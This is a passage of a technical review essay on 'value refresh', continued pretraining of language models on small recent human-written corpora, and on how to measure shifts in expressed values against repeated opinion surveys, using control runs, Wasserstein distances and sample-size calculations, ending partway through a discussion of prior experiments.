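# Continual pretraining on small recent human-written corpora as a value refresh

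## What a value refresh is and why small recent corpora are proposed

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers set its internal numbers, called weights, by training it on trillions of words, and the weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The model therefore reflects what people thought about marriage, work, religion or air travel up to the cutoff date, when its developers stopped collecting text, and not how attitudes have changed since.

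A value refresh is further training that aims to bring a model's expressed values up to date. Expressed values are the positions a model takes when asked for a judgement, and the term makes no claim about inner beliefs. One proposal uses a fresh corpus, which is a modest amount of text from after 2022 that someone has verified as human-written. Developers would train an existing model on this corpus much as they first trained the model. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure, so the case for it rests on related experiments.

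### How developers build a model

Most developers now build a model in three stages: pretraining, midtraining and post-training. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented all of them for a family of open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Pretraining accounts for most of the computing. The largest K2 model went through 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing (a token is the unit of text a model processes, about three quarters of an English word). The task throughout is to predict the next token. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of ways to keep training models after their release, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

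L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens in a passage and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Take an invented sentence, "My neighbours think flying is selfish", and treat each word as one token. After each word the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, which for the larger K2 models has about 250,000 entries. Suppose the probabilities for the words that really followed were these:

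| Text so far | Next word | Probability | Loss (−ln P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | neighbours | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| My neighbours | think | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| My neighbours think | flying | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| My neighbours think flying | is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| My neighbours think flying is | selfish | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average loss over the five predictions is about 3.55. The training program then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower that average, and shifts each weight slightly that way. The upward push on the correct word's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so "selfish" gets a push of 0.98 and "is" a push of 0.5. Text that the model already predicts well therefore changes it very little. The step might raise the probability of "selfish" from 0.02 to 0.021. Real training does this for thousands of tokens at once, and none of them are labeled as opinions. After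 training on enough sentences that express opinions, the model reproduces something like the spread of opinions among the people who wrote them.

The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but, as Chen and colleagues note, cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Midtraining comes next. The K2 Team continued next-token training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with more long documents, reasoning and code. In the NVIDIA paper *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) write that frontier models now include such a stage, and they report runs of 280 billion and 500 billion tokens, mostly from software engineering documents. This stage is relevant to a value refresh because developers already use it to train on specially chosen text late in the process.

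Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests with good answers. In preference optimisation, they raise the probability of answers people preferred relative to answers people rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring program or a person grades the attempt, and the update makes whatever succeeded more likely. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues describe training on human feedback as a "layer of manners" on top of what the model learned from its large dataset.

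Stage sizes vary a good deal. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists the counts for two smaller open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Post-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 15.1 trillion | about 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (supervised fine-tuning only) |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
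| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |

Continual pretraining means training an existing model further on new plain text, using the same next-token prediction task. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) treat midtraining as much the same thing in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. Continual pretraining is attractive because it costs less than full retraining on updated data, which Chen and colleagues call prohibitively expensive and impractical for frequent updates. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new text overwrites older abilities. The usual precaution is replay, which mixes some of the original training text back in.

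Developers have so far used continual pretraining mostly for other purposes. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reviews its use for updating facts, adapting models to fields such as medicine and adding languages. Wang and colleagues note that "societal values evolve", but they assign that problem to repeated preference training in the post-training stage and call the work on it underexplored. A value refresh would use continual pretraining on plain text instead. One reason to try this is that the model's attitudes came from plain text in the first place. However, the survey lists a lack of precise control among the weaknesses of continual learning, and developers can choose the documents but not which of the model's answers will change. Retrieval, in which the system looks up current documents when a user asks something, is a cheaper alternative, but the survey's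 comparison rates it as suitable for facts and specialist knowledge, not for preferences.

### Why 2022 divides web text

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Before then, a developer who copied pages from the web could assume that people had written nearly all of them. Afterwards, anyone could produce fluent text in seconds, and many people did.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share of web pages with text that a model had generated or edited, using 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public web archive. They ran two detectors of machine-written text and corrected for the errors of both, using pages from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors mislabel human writing. The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023, by 4.6 points a year over the next two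 years and by 8.1 points a year since January 2025, reaching about 24% in August 2026. Even among the most heavily linked sites, such as those of the European Union and the Internet Archive, the estimate was 11.6%.

Other counts are lower. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) covers 490,000 English-language pages from the same archive. The Next Web (2026) reported that roughly 10% of the 10,000 pages Pew sampled in July 2026 showed signs of machine writing. Sampling only English pages should have raised that figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more machine text in English than in other languages. Part of the gap is probably due to method, since Pew counted the pages that a single detector flagged and did not correct for its errors.

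Neither total is a good guide to a fresh corpus, because most of the web is old. Pew found signs of machine authorship in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, so a developer who gathered recent English pages at random would collect a similar share of suspect pages. Using only careful publications reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature (2026)* analyzed 7,251 open-access articles and found that the share flagged by a detector rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. Only 3.1% of the flagged articles disclosed any use of AI.

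Developers who want human text can therefore easily get it by stopping at 2022. Burden and colleagues call collections from before that year "nearly guaranteed" to be free of contamination. They compare them with steel made before 1945, which makers of sensitive instruments value because it predates the first nuclear explosions. For values, though, old text can't replace new text the way old steel can replace new steel, because text from 2021 contains no reactions to what happened in 2024.

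The other option is to use current text unfiltered, including machine output. Burden and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple example. If 1% of people wear red hats, the rest wear blue, and a model's training data is a sample of 20 people, there is a good chance (0.99^20, or about 82%) that the sample contains no red hats. The model then writes only about blue hats, its output joins the web, and the next model draws on a pool where red hats are rarer still. Minority opinions can be lost in the same way, which is why this matters for a model's values.

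Researchers call this process model collapse, and they disagree about how much weight it deserves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that the popular account misreads the science, which contains eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. The K2 Team's results also count against the alarming version. Its pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, and the resulting models compete with strong open models of their size. But the K2 Team generated that text deliberately, to teach skills such as mathematics and coding. The models' scores measure those skills and don't show whose opinions the models express.

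Even without model collapse, there is a case for using human text in a value refresh. If a chatbot whose training data ended in 2023 writes an essay in 2026, the essay will be dated 2026, but its opinions will come from older text and from the post-training choices of the chatbot's developers. A model trained on such essays to learn what people think in 2026 would mostly learn the views of earlier models. Visokay and colleagues similarly conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones, although they measured how common machine text is, not this effect.

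Recent text is mixed with machine-written text, and older text that is reliably human-written is out of date. The proposed compromise is a small corpus of recent text verified as human-written. It has to be small because someone must establish where each document came from. The hope that so small a corpus could matter comes partly from experiments like Brazilek and Tidmarsh's, which shifted the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with about 5 million tokens of documents, some three million times less text than the largest K2 model was pretrained on. However, the documents in that experiment were machine-written for the purpose and all promoted compassion towards animals. A natural corpus of the same size would contain recipes, match reports and conflicting opinions, and only a fraction of it would bear on any given question.

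### Three things a refresh might change

The smallest change a value refresh might make is to reweight attitudes the model already knows, which requires no new concepts. For example, a model with a 2021 cutoff was trained on many sentences that call flying selfish and many that treat it as normal. If opinion has shifted since then, the recent corpus will contain the two in a different ratio, and training on it will move the model's probabilities towards that ratio.

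Teaching a model about events and norms missing from its old training text is harder than rebalancing views it already has. Whether a student should tell a teacher that a chatbot drafted an essay was hardly a question before November 2022, so a model from that time has no existing views on it to rebalance. It has to learn about both the situation and people's reactions to it. Research on updating facts is more relevant here. Wang and colleagues describe benchmarks that sort knowledge into what is still true and should be retained, what is outdated and should be removed, and what is new and should be acquired. Removal suits outdated facts because they are false, but it doesn't suit attitudes that have become less common, because some people still hold them. A good refresh would make those attitudes rarer in the model's answers without erasing them.

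Finally, a refresh might change only a model's vocabulary. Chen and colleagues list new "linguistic usages" among the things that models miss after their cutoff, and a model can pick up recent slang, names and turns of phrase without changing any of its answers to questions of judgement. This outcome is easy to mistake for success because the model's loss on recent text would fall and its replies would sound more current.

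One sentence can have all three effects at once. The loss formula adds them together, so only tests after training can separate them.

### What a refresh has to achieve

A refresh first needs a test in which the model answers the same questions before and after training. The answers have to change by more than they would if the questions were merely rephrased. A lower loss on recent documents is not enough, for the reason just given.

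The change must also come from the recency of the text. Any further training changes a model's answers somewhat, and training on newspaper columns will pull them towards columnists' opinions, whatever year the columns are from. To isolate the effect of recency, a control run repeats the same training with each column replaced by a comparable one from before the cutoff. Only the change beyond what the control produces can be attributed to the value refresh.

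The change also has to survive later training. A model trained on Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for training on question-and-answer pairs with similar content, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning. Singhal and colleagues found that measurements of coding ability on the base model did not reliably predict results after post-training, so they judged each midtraining run after putting the model through the same fine-tuning. Tests of a refreshed base model alone may therefore not show how the model will behave when people use it.

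The last requirement is that developers can afford the refresh. The fresh tokens may be the smallest expense, since verification takes labour and replay adds text to the training run. If the refresh is applied to the base model, developers must also repeat the post-training that follows, which took 13.3 days of running time for the largest K2 model.

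## Measuring whether a refresh has moved a model's expressed values

A value refresh only makes sense if the model's answers lag behind public opinion. Three research teams have looked for such a lag by comparing models' answers with surveys that repeat the same questions every few years. Their conclusions seem to conflict, mostly because they averaged their results in different ways.

### Are current models out of date?

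The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about politics, religion and ethics since 1981, in rounds called waves. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) gave eight models 75 opinion questions that recur in the waves of 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022, without mentioning a year. They asked each model to write down the percentage of people who would choose each answer, and scored how closely those percentages matched the survey results. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave best.

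That counts against the idea that models are stuck in the distant past, but less strongly than it seems to. For each model, Liu and colleagues kept only the countries where its score on the latest wave came within 0.02 of the score from averaging all countries' answers. They excluded three models that had fewer than five such countries. Models matched most countries worse than the average did, so this filter favors countries where the model fits the latest wave well, which biases the comparison towards that wave. The wave also ended in 2022, so the result can't show whether GPT-5, released in August 2025, had kept up with changes since then.

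*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. It uses 10,360 pairs built from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. Each pair contains one country's answers to the same question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. The pairs cover 408 questions and 72 countries. Six models estimated the answers for each year, and also with no year given.

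The estimates with no year were closest to the newest survey in only 46–48% of cases. The rate expected by chance depends on how many survey years a question has. Llama 3.3 70B's estimates were closest to the newest survey slightly more often than chance, at 54.6% against 50% for questions with two survey years and 36.3% against 30.9% for questions with three or more.

When the prompt did name the years, the models changed their answers too little. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 70B predicted much the same answers for both years. Where public opinion had shifted strongly, the typical model estimate captured between 26% and 50% of the change, excluding cases where the model gave identical answers for both years. DeepSeek-V3 gave identical answers for 46% of the pairs with a strong shift.

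A model's static picture of opinion may blend several decades rather than reflect only an older period. Such a model will be wrong where opinion has moved and roughly right where it hasn't. Only about a fifth of the pairs showed a strong or very strong shift, so most of the changes needed from a refresh would be on a minority of questions.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, help reconcile the two results. They tested four 2026 models on 40 countries, using ten core questions from the World Values Survey that place a country on a two-dimensional map of values. Averaged over countries, every model fitted the latest wave best, as Liu and colleagues found. Country by country, the latest wave was the best match for only 36% of countries with Claude Opus 4.8, 42% with GPT-5.5 and about 57% with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. The average lag ranged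 from 4.5 years for Gemini to 7.0 for Claude. These lags are probably too high, because there is no later wave to match, so random errors can only add years.

Naming the latest survey year in the prompt hardly helped. It moved the models' answers closer to the survey by at most 0.009 on a map where the average country sits 0.40 from the center. Saha and colleagues also found little benefit from naming the newer year. If developers could fix the lag by adding a date to the prompt, they wouldn't need to train the model again to refresh its values.

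All three teams asked models to estimate what a population would say, which can differ from the values the models themselves express. A model might know that most people now accept something and still advise against it. The surveys also don't run past 2023. Developers considering a refresh therefore can't rely on these studies for the size of the lag and need to measure it on their own model.

### Choosing the questions and comparing the answers

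The test needs survey questions that pollsters asked in the same words both before the model's cutoff date and during the period the fresh corpus covers. Saha and colleagues required ordered answers (such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree") and at least 500 respondents per country and round. They removed "don't know" answers and weighted the rest to match each country's population. Their benchmark can't test a refresh on post-2022 text because the next wave of the World Values Survey had not come out when they wrote. National polls are a more likely source of questions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) drew more than 3,000 questions from two American series, Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and the General Social Survey.

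The test should also include questions on which public opinion has stayed the same, because a good refresh should not change those answers. Saha and colleagues found that models predicted a noticeable change in 30–36% of the pairs where public opinion had barely changed. Developers should search the fresh corpus for news stories about the polls, because a model trained on a poll's result can repeat it without changing any of its other answers.

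Each question needs two prompts. One asks the model to estimate how people in a given country would answer, and the other asks for the model's own position. Developers repeat the second prompt many times and count the answers. If only the estimates change after training, the model has learned about public opinion but its expressed values have not changed.

Developers then need a way to compare two sets of answers. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the total has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one set into the other. For K evenly spaced options it is

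W = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ |F₁(j) − F₂(j)|, for j from 1 to K − 1

where F(j) is the share of answers that fall on option j or any option before it. W runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for answers at opposite ends of the scale. The alignment score that Liu and colleagues used is 1 minus this distance, averaged over questions.

Saha and colleagues give the answers in Bangladesh to a question about whether army rule is a good way to govern the country:

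| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 75.6 points. Dividing by three gives 25.2 points, so W is about 0.25, a very strong shift on their scale. "Very bad" is still the most common answer in both years, so comparing only the most common answers would show no change. Saha and colleagues report that 68% of the pairs whose answers had shifted kept the same top answer. Suh and colleagues point out another flaw in scoring by the top answer. If most people say "somewhat likely", a model that says "very likely" is marked as wrong as one that says "very unlikely".

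To estimate how large a distance can arise by chance, Saha and colleagues drew two random samples of 500 people from the same set of answers. The typical distance was 0.016, and distances up to about 0.034 were quite possible, so they treat any distance up to 0.03 as no change.

Model errors are a bigger problem. Llama 3.3 70B's estimates for the newer year came within 0.05 of the survey in only about a quarter of pairs, while the public had moved by less than 0.10 in nearly four-fifths of all pairs. A model's ordinary error is often as large as the change the refresh is meant to track. The distance also omits direction, since a model that overshoots the public by 5 points scores the same as one that falls 5 points short. For both reasons, developers should record which way the answers moved as well as how far they ended up from the public.

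### Scoring free text

Most people don't give a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so the test should also cover answers in the model's own words. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) scored such answers in *Value Drifts*. They took questions that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots, removed the purely factual ones, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

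These three probabilities form the stance distribution. Bhatia and colleagues average it over the five answers to a question and then over the 50 questions on a topic, and they call the result the model's value on that topic, v. Drift magnitude is the change in v between two points in training, calculated separately for each stance:

M(stance) = v(stance, after) − v(stance, before)

Suppose a model's answers about limits on air travel average 0.20 support, 0.70 neutral and 0.10 oppose before training, and 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15 afterwards. The drift magnitudes are +0.10, −0.15 and +0.05, which always sum to zero. The model now takes a side more often, and it supports the limits more often than it opposes them.

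Drift magnitude measures how far a model's answers have moved, but not whether they moved towards the public's. To check that, developers need to pair each topic with survey questions on the same subject. Comparing average positions can be misleading when a model gives neutral answers. A model that always gives a balanced reply has the same average position as a public split evenly between support and opposition, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.5, because nobody in that public is neutral.

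The judge also makes errors. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them, which is accurate enough to detect large effects but perhaps not small ones. Those errors matter less if they are the same before and after training, so developers should use one version of the judge throughout and not tell it which model wrote an answer. Even then, an older judge might misread recent slang, which a refreshed model is likely to use more often.

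### Why the wording of a question changes the answer

The clearest evidence that multiple-choice answers are fragile comes from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gave the test to ten models. When the prompt didn't require a choice, no model picked an option more than 76% of the time, and four never did. The researchers read 100 of the answers that didn't pick an option and found that 63 argued for both sides. When the prompt required a choice, the GPT-3.5 models picked an option at least 81% of the time, but the GPT-4 models still almost never did.

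Next, they changed only the opening question, for example from "What is your opinion on" to "What is your view on". Across ten such versions, GPT-3.5's answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B's on 14. GPT-3.5's answers agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt used the word "thoughts", and disagreed when it used "view". Each model's overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

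Part of the explanation is probably that Röttger and colleagues used the setting that always returns the most likely text. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.51 and "disagree" 0.49, it will always agree, and a new wording that lowers the probability of "agree" by two percentage points will make it always disagree. A refresh that shifted the probabilities by the same amount could reverse the answer to one question and leave the answer to another unchanged. Drawing many answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, avoids this problem.

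Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured how much test settings affect the values a model appears to express. He had four small models answer 143 World Values Survey questions and scored the average squared difference between their answers and those of real respondents. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its difference from American respondents was 0.022 if it sampled its answers at random and 0.188 if it always gave the most likely one. Germany and Iran, the most dissimilar pair of countries he compared, differed by only 0.069. He recommends letting the model reason first, taking dozens of samples and reporting more than one measure.

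Libovický also compared how answers to different questions correlate, which question-by-question scores don't measure. For example, people who want a larger role for religion are more likely to hold certain views about mothers and work. Mistral 7B's sampled answers had the best average match with American answers, but the correlations between them were much further from the American pattern than those of any country he tested. A refreshed model could likewise match the public on every question without combining those opinions the way people do.

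Asking for percentages, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When they shuffled the answer options, the models' country scores before and after shuffling correlated at 0.966 or higher. However, a correlation stays high even if every score moves by the same amount, and a refresh test has to detect that kind of movement. When Saha and colleagues reworded the task as a nationally representative survey, or as a survey of 100 adults, Llama 3.3 70B's estimates moved by an average of 0.069 and 0.060 respectively. These shifts are about twice the distance they treat as no change, although their broader findings held under each wording.

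Researchers still disagree about how far forced choice distorts results. *GYROval* (2026) lists one study in which models' choices drifted towards random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options, another in which cultural alignment grew stronger without fixed options, and a third that found the two formats fairly consistent. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large-scale comparison, but accepts that it doesn't show how a model reasons without constraints. That defense is reasonable for a refresh, where the aim is to compare versions of one model. Multiple-choice questions can do this if developers give every version the same prompts in several wordings and average the results across wordings.

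Questionnaires can't replace free text. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared questionnaire results with a test built from 104 real requests and 520 possible replies to them, and concluded that questionnaires give a misleading picture of how models behave. One explanation, which *GYROval* suggests, is that a questionnaire's wording reveals what it is testing, and the model gives the socially desirable answer. If so, a refresh could change the advice a model gives about a family argument while its questionnaire answers stay the same, or the reverse. Only a test that scores both would show which had happened.

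### The control runs

In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, even ordinary instruction data shifted models' stances. Developers should therefore compare the refreshed model with three others, all from the same starting point.

| Model | Extra training text | What the comparison with the refreshed model shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshed | Recent, written by people | |
| Old-text control | Same sources and number of tokens, from before the cutoff | The effect of the text being recent |
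| Machine-text control | Recent, same number of tokens, written by a model | The effect of people having written it |
| Original | None | The total effect of the extra training |

Everything else should match, including the replay text, the training settings and any post-training that follows.

The old-text control is hard to build because the model may have already trained on many of the older articles. Training on familiar text would barely change the model, which would make recency seem more important than it is. Developers can check for this by measuring the original model's loss on both sets of articles before training. If the loss is much lower on the older set, developers should look for articles from the same period that pretraining is likely to have missed.

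The developers should also decide how closely to match topics. A newspaper from 2025 contains more stories about chatbots than one from 2021, and this change in subject matter is part of what makes a text recent. Matching the two sets topic by topic would remove some of the effect the developers want to measure. Matching publications and types of article seems a better compromise.

The machine-text control tests whether it is worth paying to verify that people wrote the text. Developers could build it by giving a model recent headlines and having it write the articles. They shouldn't have it paraphrase the original articles, because the paraphrases would carry over the human writers' opinions. If machine-written text moves the answers as far towards those of the present public as human text does, the verification added nothing that this test can detect.

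### A worked example

Suppose a survey asks whether flying abroad for a weekend is acceptable. In the older round 60% of people agree, and in the latest round 52% do. The figures for the models are invented too:

| Who answers | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Public, older survey | 60% |
| Public, latest survey | 52% |
| Original model | 61% |
| Old-text control | 60% |
| Refreshed model | 57% |

The original model is 9 points from the current public, so a complete refresh would move it by 9 points. The refreshed model moved by 4, which might suggest that training closed 44% of the gap. But the old-text control moved by 1 point with no recent text at all, so only the other 3 points can be due to recency:

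share of gap closed by recency = (60 − 57) / (61 − 52) = 3/9, or about 33%

With only two possible answers, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the shares. It is 0.09 for the original model, 0.08 for the control and 0.05 for the refreshed model, so the difference between the control and the refreshed model is the same 3 points.

Now suppose the machine-text control gives 58%. Recent text of any kind would then account for 2 of the 3 points, and human authorship for the remaining 1. The developers have to establish that this 1-point difference is real before deciding whether it justifies the cost of verification.

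The fraction can also mislead when the gap is small. If the original model had started at 55%, the gap would have been only 3 points, and a 3-point movement would have counted as closing all of it. Developers should report the movement in points alongside the fraction, and omit the fraction for questions where the original model's answers were already close to the public's.

### How many answers the test needs

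Differences of a few points are hard to tell from chance. The standard formula for the number of answers needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 5-point difference near 50%, the part in square brackets is about 0.5, so n is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 answers per model. The example above needs more, because the difference between the control and the refreshed model is only 3 points. Detecting 57% against 60% takes about 4,200 answers from each.

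The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence about a model's values in general. Asking about weekend flights 1,570 times measures the model's answer to that question very precisely but gives no information about its views on marriage or work. If the model is set to always return its most likely answer, the repeats add almost nothing even for that one question. Saha and colleagues repeated prompts with that setting and got identical estimates in 90.5% of comparisons.

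Statisticians estimate the loss with a simple correction. If a test has m answers per question, and answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of answers is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A test with 157 questions and 10 answers per question produces 1,570 answers. If the correlation between answers to the same question (ρ) is 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,570 / 5.5, or about 285, which is far too small to detect a 5-point difference.

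A better approach is to give every model the same questions and treat the question as the unit of analysis. For each question, the developers subtract the refreshed model's share from the control's, count the difference as positive if it goes the way the public moved, and then average the differences across questions. A strong lean that all the models share on a question cancels out in the subtraction, so it no longer adds noise.

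If each model answers each question 40 times, spread over several wordings, and the true effect of recency varies by about 10 points from one question to the next, the measured differences will have a standard deviation of about 15 points. Detecting an average effect of 3 points then takes 7.84 × (15/3)², or about 196 questions, which means about 7,800 answers per model. Generating these answers takes little compute compared with the training, but it may be difficult to find 196 repeated questions on which public opinion has clearly shifted since the model's cutoff.

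Training also introduces random variation that extra questions can't reduce. If the developers trained the refreshed model again on the same articles in a different order, its answers would be slightly different. With a single training run of each kind, a 3-point difference might be due entirely to this variation. The thorough solution is to repeat every run several times. Repeating only the old-text control takes less compute, and the spread of its results gives a rough guide to how large a difference must be before it is probably not due to chance.

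## How far small corpora have moved models' expressed views

The weekend-flights example used invented figures, so it doesn't show how far a real corpus can move a model. Several research teams have measured such shifts, but most trained their models on text they had written or generated to promote a particular value. Only a few used ordinary text, as a value refresh would.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts

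The closest precedent for a refresh is also one of the oldest experiments. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on mostly political text from the United States. GPT-2 predicts the next token, as current models do, while RoBERTa fills in missing words. They built six corpora: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit posts, and Reddit posts on non-political subjects. They used only established media sources because they wanted to know whether respectable writing could also shift a model's politics, and they filtered out hateful text to avoid creating hateful models.

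The left-leaning Reddit corpus contained about 797,000 posts averaging 44.5 tokens, or roughly 35 million tokens. By the same calculation, the non-political posts came to about 33 million tokens and the right-leaning ones to about 47 million. Feng and colleagues describe all six corpora as similar in size. Training made up to 20 passes over a corpus, so training on the left-leaning posts could cover about 700 million tokens, counting repeats.

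The researchers measured each model's political leaning with the Political Compass Test, which gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the total probability of words such as "agree" with that of words such as "oppose". GPT-2 wrote replies, and another model classified each one as agreement or disagreement.

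Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. Left-leaning Reddit posts had the largest effect, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a 20-point scale. Other changes were much smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and its economic score by 0.61, while the news corpora changed the social score by 0.64 and the economic score by 0.90. Feng and colleagues call most of the shifts relatively small and conclude that the leanings a model acquires in its original pretraining are hard to change.

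Shifts in opposite directions probably cancelled out in the 1.60 figure, because the 6-point shift alone would bring the average size of the three Reddit shifts to at least 2. Prompt wording might explain a shift as small as 0.64, though probably not the 6-point one. Röttger and colleagues later found that rewording a question can change newer models' scores on this test a lot, although Feng and colleagues did reword their prompts and describe the answers as moderately stable.

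Feng and colleagues also divided each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office, and trained separate copies of both models on the earlier and later text. This is the part of the experiment most like a refresh. It closely resembles comparing a refreshed model with an old-text control, since the sources and training settings stay the same and the date changes. In most cases the model trained on later text ended up further from the political center, which the researchers attribute to the growing polarization of American politics. Less predictably, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics when trained on right-leaning Reddit posts from after the split than on those from before it, perhaps because anti-establishment feeling had grown in those forums.

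The comparison has flaws that a refresh experiment would need to avoid. The later corpora were larger, with 558,000 left-leaning Reddit posts from after the split against 238,000 from before it, so extra training may account for some of the extra movement. RoBERTa came out in 2019, so its original training text probably already included some writing from after the split. The researchers also measured distance from the center, not closeness to public opinion, so a model that exaggerated the change in opinion would score much like one that tracked it.

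Feng and colleagues then tried to produce an extreme model by training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes. Its economic score stayed near the center, and its social score moved somewhat but stayed far from the extremes of −10 and 10. More partisan training therefore doesn't reliably produce a larger shift. One likely reason is that training moves a model towards the mix of opinions in its corpus, and even partisan forums contain disagreement.

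The shifts also had small effects outside the questionnaire, on a task that did not involve giving political opinions. The researchers fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. On hate speech against LGBTQ+ people, the copy trained on left-leaning news scored 90.2 and the copy trained on right-leaning news scored 88.9. On hate speech against men, the first scored 85.6 and the second scored 86.9.

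### News coverage and Wikipedia edits

The training data for RoBERTa and GPT-2 already included plenty of text about abortion and taxes. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) tested a subject that was new to their model. They trained copies of BERT, an earlier model that also fills in missing words, each on a single week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio. Each week came just before one of four Pew surveys from March to June 2020, which also asked respondents for their main news source.

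The researchers turned survey questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one about closing most businesses that could be completed with "necessary" or "unnecessary". They scored each answer by adding up the probabilities of the answer and its synonyms, then dividing the trained copy's total by the original BERT's. They then checked whether an answer's score rose with the share of the outlet's audience who chose it. The correlation was 0.458, against 0.274 for the original BERT. Squared, these correlations mean the scores account for about 21% and 8% of the variation in survey answers.

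The uncertainty ranges of the two correlations overlap slightly (0.350 to 0.553 and 0.151 to 0.388). The scoring method also mattered more than the training, since the trained copies' correlation fell to 0.190 without synonym grouping. However, the correlation was higher where the training text better matched how an audience got its news, which suggests that the news itself had an effect. It was 0.54 for the *New York Times* website and 0.38 for the Fox website. Of the *Times* audience, 59% got their news mainly online, compared with 22% of the Fox audience.

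This is encouraging for a refresh, since training on a week of recent text brought a model's probabilities closer to public opinion on a subject its earlier training hadn't covered. But Chu and colleagues selected only articles about the coronavirus, so every document was relevant to the questions. Correlation also measures whether the model's scores and the survey results vary together, not whether their values match. The researchers needed another statistical model to convert BERT's scores into percentages of respondents, and the scores alone can't show whether a model has moved too far or not far enough.

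In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied passages on animal welfare that volunteers had added to Wikipedia articles about supermarkets, restaurant chains, politicians and similar subjects. They trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a current small model, on 118 of these passages and another copy on 118 random Wikipedia passages. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

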